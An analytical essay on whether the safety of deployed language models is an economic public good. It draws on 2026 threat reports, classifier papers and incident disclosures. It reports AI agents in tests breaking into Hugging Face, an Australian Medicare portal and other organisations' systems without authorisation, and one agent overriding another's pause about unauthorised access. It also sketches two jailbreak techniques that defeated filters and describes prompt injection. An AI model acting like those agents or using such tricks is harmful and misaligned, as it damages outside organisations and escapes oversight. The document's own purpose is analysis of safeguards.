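# The safety of deployed AI models as a public good

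## What it means to call a model's safety a public good

In economics, a public good is something that many people can enjoy at once without using it up, and that no supplier can practically withhold from those who do not pay. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Since at least 2016, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI safety is also a public good. Today the argument applies to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A single company trains each model and serves it to millions of people. If the company makes its model harder to misuse, some of the benefit goes to people who have never paid for it or used it.

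A fraud case shows who those people are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a ring, very likely based in Cambodia, that used the company's ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, pose as investment experts and as police officers demanding fines, forge passports and legal notices, and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. Going by the scammers' messages, the ring may have been in contact with hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses. OpenAI banned the accounts after a lead from WhatsApp.

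Now take whoever was next on the ring's list. That person needed a messaging app to become a target, and no account with OpenAI. If the ban kept the message from going out, or left it clumsy enough to see through, the person got the benefit for free and will never find out. (A filter that blocks the forged legal notice at the moment of the request does the same for the same person, only sooner. The ban came too late for the people whom the ring had already reached.)

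### How developers safeguard a model

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a deployed model from causing or assisting harm, and developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a phishing page, by having people or another model rank its answers and then rewarding the better ones. Separate programs called classifiers scan what users send and what the model produces, and block whatever falls into a category of harm. Staff also watch how accounts behave over days or weeks and ban the abusive ones. Developers can restrict the most sensitive capabilities to vetted users.

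None of these is reliable alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes Claude, describes several kinds of failure. An Iranian operator used Claude to build spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards were less effective once the operator split the work into small pieces across later sessions. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. No single message revealed the fraud, so someone had to look at the accounts as a whole and ban them.

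Robustness to misuse is how hard it is to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. It is a matter of degree, and developers can pay for more or less of it, which makes it an economic question.

### Four kinds of good, and how much of one to supply

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep non-payers out at reasonable cost. The grid below combines the two properties, with examples from *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026).

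| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: food | Common-pool good: fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a streaming service | Public good: street lighting |

Stinckwich and colleagues, following the political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, stress that non-rivalry and non-excludability come in degrees. A toll road, for example, is non-rival late at night but quite rival during rush hour.

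In United Nations usage, a "digital public good" is open software, data, content or an AI system that meets a published standard. The term is easy to confuse with safety as a public good, but it concerns who may use something. A model that anyone can download for free can still be dangerous, and a closed commercial model can protect people who have no access to it.

Economists call the effect on the person on the scammers' list an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. If a scammer buys a chatbot subscription, the target is not a party to the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual imagery that someone makes of a person without consent, where the victim bears psychological and social costs. According to the same report, companies have less reason to spend on prevention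 when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An externality need not involve a public good, though. A safeguard that spares one person a blackmail attempt has an external benefit, but one that is hardly shared.

How much of a non-rival good should there be? The standard answer goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on public expenditure. For a sandwich, one compares the cost with what the sandwich is worth to the person who eats it. A street light is worth something to everyone on the street at the same time, so one has to add those values up. The Samuelson condition is the rule that a non-rival good should be supplied until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals its marginal cost:

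MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q)

Here q is the amount of the good, MBᵢ is what one more unit is worth to person i, and MC is what that unit costs to make.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week of work on a model's fraud filter costs $10,000. The q-th week is worth $40,000/q to the developer in avoided complaints and bad press. The fourth week just pays for itself, so the developer stops there. But a million people outside the company also gain 20/q cents each from that q-th week, or $200,000/q in total. Adding the developer's own benefit gives $240,000/q, which falls to $10,000 only in week 24. The developer therefore leaves out twenty weeks of work, each worth at least the $10,000 it costs. Each outsider loses about 34 cents as a result, which is too little for anyone to organise a payment over.

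(The condition rests on non-rivalry alone, so it holds for club goods as well. The difference is that the owner of a club good can charge at the door and recover at least some of the cost.)

### From two premises to free-riding

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, made the case for AI systems in a few paragraphs of a paper whose main proposal is a public trust to control training data. By safe systems they mean, broadly, systems that people can steer and that inhibit clear misuse such as political violence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

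1. Nobody has to pay in order to benefit from the safe operation of a system, so safety is non-excludable.
2. There is no numerical limit to how many people can benefit from it, so safety is also non-rival, and hence a public good.
3. Certain training data makes systems safer, for example human rankings that teach a model to be harmless. Such data is often extremely expensive to produce.
4. Since safety is a public good, developers have a reason to free-ride on this data, that is, to contribute little or nothing because they benefit from what others supply.

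They add that developers who cut corners on safety can win market share. Their example is Microsoft, the first big company to put a chatbot into its search engine. The chatbot then behaved aggressively and manipulatively towards users.

Each premise needs its own test. Saying that nobody has to pay is weaker than saying that nobody can be kept out, since a museum with free entry can still turn people away.

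There is also a gap between the second step and the fourth. The premises are about people who benefit when a system behaves well, most of whom will never build a model. The free-riders in the conclusion are rival developers who wait for somebody else to collect the data. The good behaviour and the data are different goods with different beneficiaries, and showing that one is public does not show that the other is. A developer could keep the data as a trade secret while the good behaviour it produces protects everybody, or could publish the data while a careless rival makes no use of it.

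A company that ships early under competitive pressure and lets strangers bear the risk is producing an externality, so rushing to gain market share isn't really free-riding either. Microsoft presumably wasn't counting on a competitor's safety work when it hurried its chatbot out.

The conclusion can still hold, because underinvestment does not depend on free-riding. It is enough that a developer pays the whole cost of a safeguard and receives only part of the benefit, as in the fraud filter example. The rest of the benefit need not go to bystanders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer provides a language model to several competing deployers, the firms that build it into products. The developer may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the surplus its investment creates, while the deployers generally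 invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. This result comes from a game-theoretic model rather than data from an actual market, but it counts against the claim that every firm in the chain will underinvest.

The weakest point in the argument, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that whether a careful developer loses out depends on how customers respond to safety. They think it plausible that people keep using a product shown to enable misuse because it is useful. If customers did leave, the developer would itself benefit more from each week of work on the filter. If that benefit were $120,000/q instead of $40,000/q, the developer in the example would stop at week 12 rather than week 4. But the total benefit would also rise, to $320,000/q, which does not fall to $10,000 until week 32. The developer would still stop twenty weeks too early, because it would not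 count the benefit to outsiders.

### The claim before and after 2023

The idea predates chatbots of this kind. The research group AI Impacts (2016), in an essay on global public goods, counted "friendly AI" among them, meaning a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human abilities) that benefits humanity. The essay used the economist Scott Barrett's scheme, which sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. It compared solving the technical problems of control to defending against an asteroid, where one country's effort can be enough. It treated keeping any one country from seizing the benefits as more like the non-use of nuclear weapons, where every country has to hold back.

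That is quite different from a fraud filter. The essay is about governments, and it explicitly sets aside the case where companies lead development. It also defines a public good, roughly, as a desirable good that private companies are likely to undersupply. This definition assumes underinvestment, which Chan and colleagues at least try to derive from the properties of the good.

By 2024 the phrase had reached international declarations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares four of them. The best known came from a September meeting in Venice, where leading scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. They were referring to technical safety measures and verification. A Chinese report with almost the same phrase in its title, released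 in Shanghai in July, was mostly about the capacity to govern AI. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed at the United Nations, focused on sharing scientific understanding and applied the phrase to AI itself. A United Nations advisory body took the broadest view, which included scientific knowledge, standards and institutional capacity.

The comparison appeared in March 2025, in a report by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions. Blomquist and colleagues do not pick a winner among the framings. They propose that AI involves public goods at several layers:

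- At the technical layer is the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, which they liken to clean air, along with the tests and protocols that developers can share. Unlike clean air, somebody has to build all of this and keep it in repair.
- At the knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI. It gains value as more people take part, but the expertise is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The report leaves open whether this knowledge is a public good in its own right or a tool for producing one.
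- At the institutional layer are governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents. Any country can copy a procedure. The specialists who can carry it out are scarce, and whoever employs them can keep them from others, at least for a while.

The report's most useful idea is the distinction it draws at all three layers between the good itself and the tools for supplying it. A tool can be rival or excludable even when the result is neither. Blomquist and colleagues also expect owners to hold some tools back, because safety techniques are often entangled with capabilities. Better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings may help its overseers but may also help someone build a more powerful and riskier system, so a state that fears its rivals will be slow to share them.

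The technical layer, however, still groups a testing protocol with the safety of the system that passes the test, and it does not distinguish a safe system from a safe world.

### Four things that "safety" covers

Whether AI safety is a public good depends a great deal on which of four things the word stands for.

*Safety knowledge* is knowledge of how to make models safe, such as a training method or a way of testing for misuse. The public-good claim has its longest history here. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of making AI companies release small open counterparts of their models, takes up Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that invention is a public good. Others can copy an idea, so private firms invest less in ideas than society would like. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety research, which has large upfront costs and spills over to others.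 Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, replaces some human rankings with feedback from a model. It is a public good because any competitor can read the paper and use the method without stopping Anthropic from using it. If the company had kept the method secret, it would still have been non-rival but also excludable, which would have made it a club good.

A *safeguard* is a particular measure in operation, and its owner decides what it covers. For example, a researcher planning work on a bird-flu virus with enhanced pandemic potential ended up using Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the company's biological classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. A classifier like that is closest to a club good, since a developer could also license it to some deployers and refuse it to others. The time of the investigators behind an account ban is an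 ordinary private good. It is excludable, and it is rival because they can't spend the same hour investigating both dating apps and spyware, even if what they achieve with that time is not a private good.

*Model behaviour* is what one deployed model does when people use it, and it falls into two categories. If a chatbot declines to write a phishing page, the benefit goes to the people who would have received the link, and nobody can charge them for it. If the same chatbot declines to give its own user a dangerous dose of a medicine, the benefit goes to people with access to the chatbot, which the company can cut off. The company also gains from both refusals, at least in reputation. Economists call an activity an impure public good when it has a private benefit for the supplier and a public benefit for others.

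The *risk level* is how much danger people are in, given the combined effects of every model, attacker and other defence. It is the same kind of good as a stable climate or a low risk of world war, which Blomquist and colleagues give as examples of global public goods. Of the four, it fits the definition best, and it is the only one that no single developer supplies.

The last two can differ widely, as a case in OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), shows. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to the report, the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its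 own machines. The model behaved safely, but the prime minister was apparently little or no safer as a result. The refusal may have made the campaign slower or less effective, but the report does not establish whether it did.

Something similar happened in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local models.

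Safety at the level of the model still matters in such cases. The bird-flu researcher had to make do with a weaker model and, by Anthropic's estimate, got substantially less help from it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes too far in the other direction when it comes close to treating model-level safety as irrelevant. It traces safety failures to the setting in which people deploy a model, to missing logs and to the incentives of operators, and treats them as properties of "systems in society". The risk level does depend on much besides models, though, and it can fall without any change in them. In the Cambodian case WhatsApp acted first, and banning a scammer's account doesn't change the model's answers to anyone else.

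## Does protecting one person leave less protection for others?

Chan and colleagues call safety non-rival because it is not a limited resource. That is true of a published training method, but an investigator's time is limited. The test for knowledge, safeguards, model behaviour and the risk level is whether anyone who already benefits becomes less protected when one more person benefits.

### Protection that nobody uses up

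Any number of developers can use published knowledge, such as Constitutional AI, at the same time without leaving less for others. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing, funding and specialists needed for the research are all rival. But only the work of finding a method uses these resources, and later users of the method don't add to the amount used.

Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that safety techniques may be less non-rival when states compete, because the techniques are entangled with capabilities. But a state that shares such a technique can still use it as before, and loses only its lead over other states, which is rival by definition.

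Training a model to refuse harmful requests can protect one person without leaving less protection for others. The tendency to refuse is part of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Applying it takes no extra computing and probably saves some, since a refusal is shorter than, say, a phishing page. Refusing to write a phishing page protects only the people that page would have reached, but the tendency to refuse remains for the next request. The refusal also doesn't shift the harm from one stranger to another, as a burglar alarm can when it sends the burglar next door. A scammer gets the same refusal whichever target he has in mind, although he may get a different answer from another company's model.

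The risk level is non-rival almost by definition. If a pandemic becomes less likely, it becomes less likely for everybody, and population growth doesn't reduce the benefit to each person. An additional potential fraud target may even make the others slightly safer, because a fraud ring with a fixed staff can only chat with so many people.

Whether safety work is worth doing can depend on non-rivalry, meaning that protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. Suppose an upgrade to a model's refusal training has a one-time cost of $30 million. It lowers the chance of losing $1,000 to a scam by 1 in 2,000 for each of 100 million people, which saves each of them an expected 50 cents. The benefits total $50 million, so the upgrade is worth making. No single person would pay even one dollar for it, but they would all come out ahead if each paid 30 cents.

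If the same $30 million bought a rival kind of protection, such as a call centre that could look after only a million people, the benefits would come to $500,000, far less than the cost. The refusal upgrade has no such limit, and its benefits exceed its cost once it protects more than 60 million people.

### What a filter costs each time it runs

Automated filters look like an exception, because they use computing power on every request. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything else the models read, such as files and search results. The cost of checking therefore rises as people use the models more.

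The amount of extra computing a safeguard needs depends on its design. Anthropic has published figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples that follow a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. They are meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original version added 23.7% to the computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

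*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves computation by skipping its more demanding check for most traffic. As a model generates an answer, it produces internal activations, long lists of numbers that are normally discarded. The system uses a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of these numbers, to score how harmful the exchange looks. For a Google model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for even a small separate model. Only exchanges that score above a threshold go to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of the traffic reached this second stage.

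Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the resulting overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The paper itself gives 3.5%, but that is a share of the older filter's overhead, which was 23.7% of the model's own computing. The two figures roughly agree, since 3.5% of 23.7% is a little under 1%.

The new filter flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, which flatters the new design. The old figure counted conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. And when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. (The 0.05% also includes any requests that the filter was right to stop, so the rate of mistakes must be somewhat lower.)

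The saving doesn't seem to have reduced protection. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both versions of the filter. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older one in 695,000 attempts, and one in the newer one in 198,000. At the old rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts. The newer filter is therefore probably better, though a difference that small could be luck.

Filters that cover more kinds of request trigger more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions, including mistaken triggers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, with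 falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. These newest figures are relative, and they don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

| Safeguard | Covers | Extra computing | How often it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Weapons | 23.7% | 0.38% more refusals, counting conversations |
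| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | Weapons | About 1% | 0.05% of queries |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 | Hacking, biology, chemistry, copying | – | Under 5% of sessions |

None of this makes a filter rival, because its cost depends on how many requests come in, not on how many people it protects. If a million people get their first phone tomorrow and scammers can now reach them, the filter protects them too, and the computing bill doesn't change. If a million people subscribe to the model, the bill goes up, but everyone remains as protected as before. The cost per use does affect whether a safeguard is worth making. The $30 million upgrade, with its $50 million of benefits, would still have been worth making if it had also required $12 million of computing over its lifetime, but not if it had required $25 million, because the total would then have been $55 million.

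Computing can still run short for a while. If checking adds an overhead of 23.7%, a company with a fixed number of chips can answer only about 808 requests with the computing that would otherwise answer 1,000. With an overhead of 1%, it can answer 990. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity. Such a shortage limits users' access to the model, but it reduces other people's protection only if the company saves computing by checking less.

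### Where protection does run out

Human review is the part of safety that most obviously gets congested. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "rivalry threshold" for the point at which a language model becomes congested. The paper is about access to models, but the idea fits a team that reviews suspicious accounts fairly well.

Suppose the team can examine 400 accounts a day. If the filters flag 300, an extra case doesn't delay any others. If they flag 500, the team falls 100 accounts further behind each day, and after a month it has a backlog of 3,000, more than a week's work. If it takes cases in order, a fraud ring discovered on day 30 continues for another week, and the people it cheats in that week are less protected because other people's cases came first. A sensible team would take the worst cases first, but that would shift the delay to minor frauds rather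 than remove it.

How soon a team reaches this point depends partly on how often its filter stops a query. Suppose a service handled 100 million queries a day and staff had to review everything the filter stopped. They would have 380,000 cases a day at a rate of 0.38%, and 50,000 at a rate of 0.05%. Both are too many to review by hand. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks with a second, more powerful set of classifiers that do not run in real time. It does vet by hand the users who want a model without the weapons filters, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. Each application takes up staff time, so other applicants have to wait.

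Other defences, such as safety tests, become less effective as more people learn about them. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model was trained on the answers. Chan and colleagues, who raise this problem for evaluations in general, suggest that a public data trust could hold the most important test data separately. Sharing a secret test with one careful partner does little harm, but each additional holder could also leak it. If every holder has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking the test, the yearly risk of a leak is 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten.

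Filters have a milder version of the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically find new ways round defences that used to work, and they describe two that defeated the older classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and has the model put them back together. In the other, the attacker has the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looks innocent to a filter that reads it without the question. Such tricks are non-rival too, because whoever finds one can share it with any number of people and keep using it.

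Yet the same paper describes the new design in detail, including how much weight the final score gives to the probe and to the separate classifier. Publishing these details probably does Anthropic little harm, because an outsider who knows the design still can't run the probe, which reads the activations of a closed model. Cryptographers similarly publish a cipher and keep the key secret. So developers can share most of what others could learn from a filter, and it is the particular trained copy that becomes less effective over time.

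The calculation therefore differs between safety measures. For a published method or a trained-in refusal, it is enough to add up everyone's benefits and compare them with the cost of producing it once. A filter is also non-rival, but the cost of computing for each request must be subtracted from the benefits. Human review above its capacity is congestible, and so is a secret defence with many holders. Each additional case or holder harms people the defence already serves, and that harm must be subtracted too.

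### One level of strictness for everybody

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a separate problem, because it doesn't leave anyone with less protection. Making a model stricter for the sake of some people makes it a worse product for others, much as a street lamp can help pedestrians and disturb someone sleeping nearby.

Anthropic made this trade-off openly with Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. As a safety margin, the filter deliberately blocked requests that were very likely harmless. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August the company retrained the filter on more detailed rules, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about lab results and symptoms now reach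 Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Part of that conflict came only from imprecise filtering. A filter that can tell a question about a blood test from one about a pathogen serves patients better without, as far as Anthropic could tell, exposing anyone else to more danger. The rest of the conflict is harder to resolve. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with work like that can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sends it, and you can't tell which by reading the request more carefully.

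People who want different amounts of a sandwich can buy different amounts, but everyone gets the same amount of a non-rival good, so the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 to vary the price instead. Each person would pay a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to them. At the right level of the good, these personal prices add up to the marginal cost, and everyone would choose that level at their own price.

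In this example with invented numbers, three people are affected by the same model, and each step of strictness costs $6 to provide. The table shows how much the q-th step is worth to each person.

| | Value of step q | Steps wanted if free | Lindahl price per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander, a possible scam target | 12 − q | 12 | $8 |
| Office user | 4 − q | 4 | $0 |
| Virologist | −q/2 | 0 | −$2 |

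The three values add up to 16 − 2.5q, which equals the cost of $6 a step at q = 4, so four steps is the right level by the Samuelson condition. The bystander pays $8 a step, the office user pays nothing, and the virologist receives $2 a step as compensation for the refusals she puts up with. These payments add up to the $6 cost. At these prices all three would pick four steps. If strictness were free, the bystander would pick twelve, the office user four and the virologist none.

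Nobody can charge such prices for a model's safety, because the developer doesn't know what strictness is worth to each person, and people have reason to mislead it. Samuelson objected in the 1954 paper that someone who expects to pay according to their benefit will understate it. The virologist has reason to exaggerate how much the refusals bother her. The bystander may have no account with the company and so would never receive a bill.

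Misuse creates a problem that street lamps don't have. A scammer may lose the most from a strict model, so a scheme that compensates people for their losses from strictness might pay him the most. Excluding him would require identifying him, but Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research.

Developers vary the strictness of safeguards between customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic launched them at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and customers must pass a check on who they are to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. For everyone else, Anthropic is building "a range of account trust signals" into the filters.

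This helps the virologist a lot, but it doesn't give each bystander their own level of protection. If someone steals a vetted laboratory's login, the danger rises for people everywhere, including those who would have paid the most for stricter safeguards. That is presumably why the vetting covers information security.

Some users pay when Lindahl pricing would compensate them. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model produces any output, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive. A virologist whose harmless question triggers the filter by mistake therefore pays for the refusal.

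## Can anyone be shut out of the benefit?

Chan and colleagues call safety non-excludable because nobody has to pay for it. The stricter test is whether a developer could exclude non-payers at reasonable cost. The answer depends on whether the beneficiary is a bystander whom someone could harm with the model, a user of the model, or a rival developer who wants to copy a safety method.

### Bystanders

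A developer usually can't withhold protection from one possible fraud victim. It would need a model that helps a scammer target that person but refuses to help him target paying customers, and the request usually doesn't reveal the target. A scammer who asks for a romance script may not have decided whom to send it to, and someone who asks how to make a virus more contagious is a danger to people he couldn't list. Refusing either request protects all the potential victims, whether or not they are customers.

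Some users name the victim in their request. A developer could keep a list of subscribers and block, say, sexual deepfakes only of the people on it. The software would probably be cheap, but the company would be charging people for protection from its own product, and the lawsuits and bad publicity would presumably cost it more than it could collect in fees. This makes the protection non-excludable, since a good is non-excludable if people can't be excluded from it at reasonable cost. For named victims, though, the obstacles to exclusion are legal and reputational rather than technical.

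Failures reach people who are not the developer's customers. In several incidents in 2026, AI models gained access to the systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) traced it to models that it was testing for hacking ability. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was at the time still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. Hugging Face used commercial AI models from providers it does not name, so it may have been an OpenAI customer, but OpenAI's models broke in because they were looking for the answers to a test.

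Others were affected incidentally. By late July, OpenAI had counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had entered during the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an intrusion into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about the break-in until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there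 was no evidence of access to patient records. The magazine's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The press accounts don't say whether the government was an OpenAI customer. If the portal had held patient records, the people exposed would have been Australians with Medicare cover, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT.

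Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It does not name the organisations or say whether they were customers. One lost control of a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, a security company that Claude had never targeted, ran one of 15 systems that executed a malicious program Claude had published. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified them in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

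It is hard to see how anyone could have sold these organisations protection in advance. Neither Anthropic nor the security company knew that the company was at risk from Claude.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the safeguards on deployed models. None of them involved a criminal misusing a product, and the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened in tests for which the developers had deliberately left off the usual safeguards. The incidents show that harm reaches outsiders, but not that an ordinary safeguard would have stopped it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. If that is right, they would have protected the security company without it paying for them. But this is Anthropic's own judgement, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

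### Users and their agents

Users also need protection from the model itself. It may give them bad medical or financial advice. If it works as an agent that reads their email and handles their files, it may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message. An agent that mistakes these for its user's instructions may send the attacker private documents.

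Agents can be suggestible. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted a go-ahead and gave it six minutes. Those agents were in a test, but a customer's agent with the same weakness would endanger the customer.

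If a developer trains its agent to ignore planted instructions, every user of the agent benefits and none of them uses the protection up. The developer can still shut people out by closing their accounts, refusing to serve their country, or keeping the hardened version for a more expensive plan. That makes the protection a club good, and the developer can charge for it in the subscription price.

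Charging for a non-rival good has its own cost. Suppose 10 million subscribers each value the protection at $1 a year, and 5 million users of the free version each value it at 20 cents. Once the developer has trained the better agent, giving it to the free users too costs almost nothing extra (assuming it needs no more computing to run) and is worth $1 million a year to them. If the developer keeps it for subscribers to sell more subscriptions, that $1 million of annual benefit is lost.

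The benefit also reaches people outside the club of users. A hijacked agent can send fraudulent messages to everyone in its owner's address book, and a nurse who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may give it to a patient. Neither the contacts nor the patient has an account with the developer, but it can't protect the nurse from the error without protecting the patient too. Safety for users is therefore partly an impure public good. Governments can also forbid companies to sell basic safety as an extra, much as they don't let carmakers sell brakes as an option. Users would then have a right to the protection, but the only non-users who would need it are those the product's mistakes could harm.

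### Rival developers

A developer can stop others from using a safety method by keeping it secret, and intellectual property rules may also restrict its use. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, arguing that the knowledge eventually influences practice across the field, where researchers have usually published their papers and code openly.

Once OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, it could not stop competitors from acting on the warning. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for similar incidents. By the next day it had identified all three of its incidents, some of them months old. It paid OpenAI nothing for the warning. OpenAI could have withheld the warning, at least for a time, because Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it reported the break-in on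 16 July.

Anthropic learned for free that it should investigate, but it had to use its own staff and records to do so. Similarly, a rival that adopts a published training method avoids the expense of inventing it but still has to bear the expense of using it.

Developers also have reasons for secrecy besides competition. After OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, OpenAI reported the flaw so the company could fix it. Publishing the details before a fix was ready would have helped attackers. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript of its incidents but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. In cases like these, temporarily withholding information from some people makes bystanders safer.

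Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust that would make commercial developers pay a share of their revenue for most of its training data, and would check what they did with it. Data that makes models safer would be exempt from those conditions and open to anyone, so that other developers could use it and outsiders could look for problems in it. Whether safety data is excludable therefore depends partly on what its holder decides. A developer can also share a method with only a few chosen rivals.

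### Shutting people out of a capability

Developers increasingly decide who may use the most dangerous abilities of their models. Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers.

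Such arrangements are known as tiered access, and they can look like proof that safety is excludable after all, since most people can't get in. What those people can't get, however, is the capability. The protection that comes from restricting it is available to everyone:

| | Gets the full hacking capability | Is protected from its misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted security team | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary subscriber | No | Yes |
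| Person with no account | No | Yes |
| Criminal whom the developer turned away | No | Yes |

Even a criminal whom a safe model refuses to help benefits from its safety, because other criminals could have used the model against him. Similarly, a pharmacy that locks up its opioids keeps people from the drugs, and this protects everyone in the neighbourhood, including people who never go there, from overdoses and theft.

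The two kinds of exclusion are harder to separate when a defender is shut out. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and first tried leading models from commercial providers. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders.

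A defender's work can also protect other people, and the number depends on what the defender fixes. A security team with special access to an AI model might use it to fix a weakness in its own servers, which protects its company and customers. If the team finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to the maker, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of the AI company. Access to the model is a club good in both cases, but the benefit in the second case is close to a public good.

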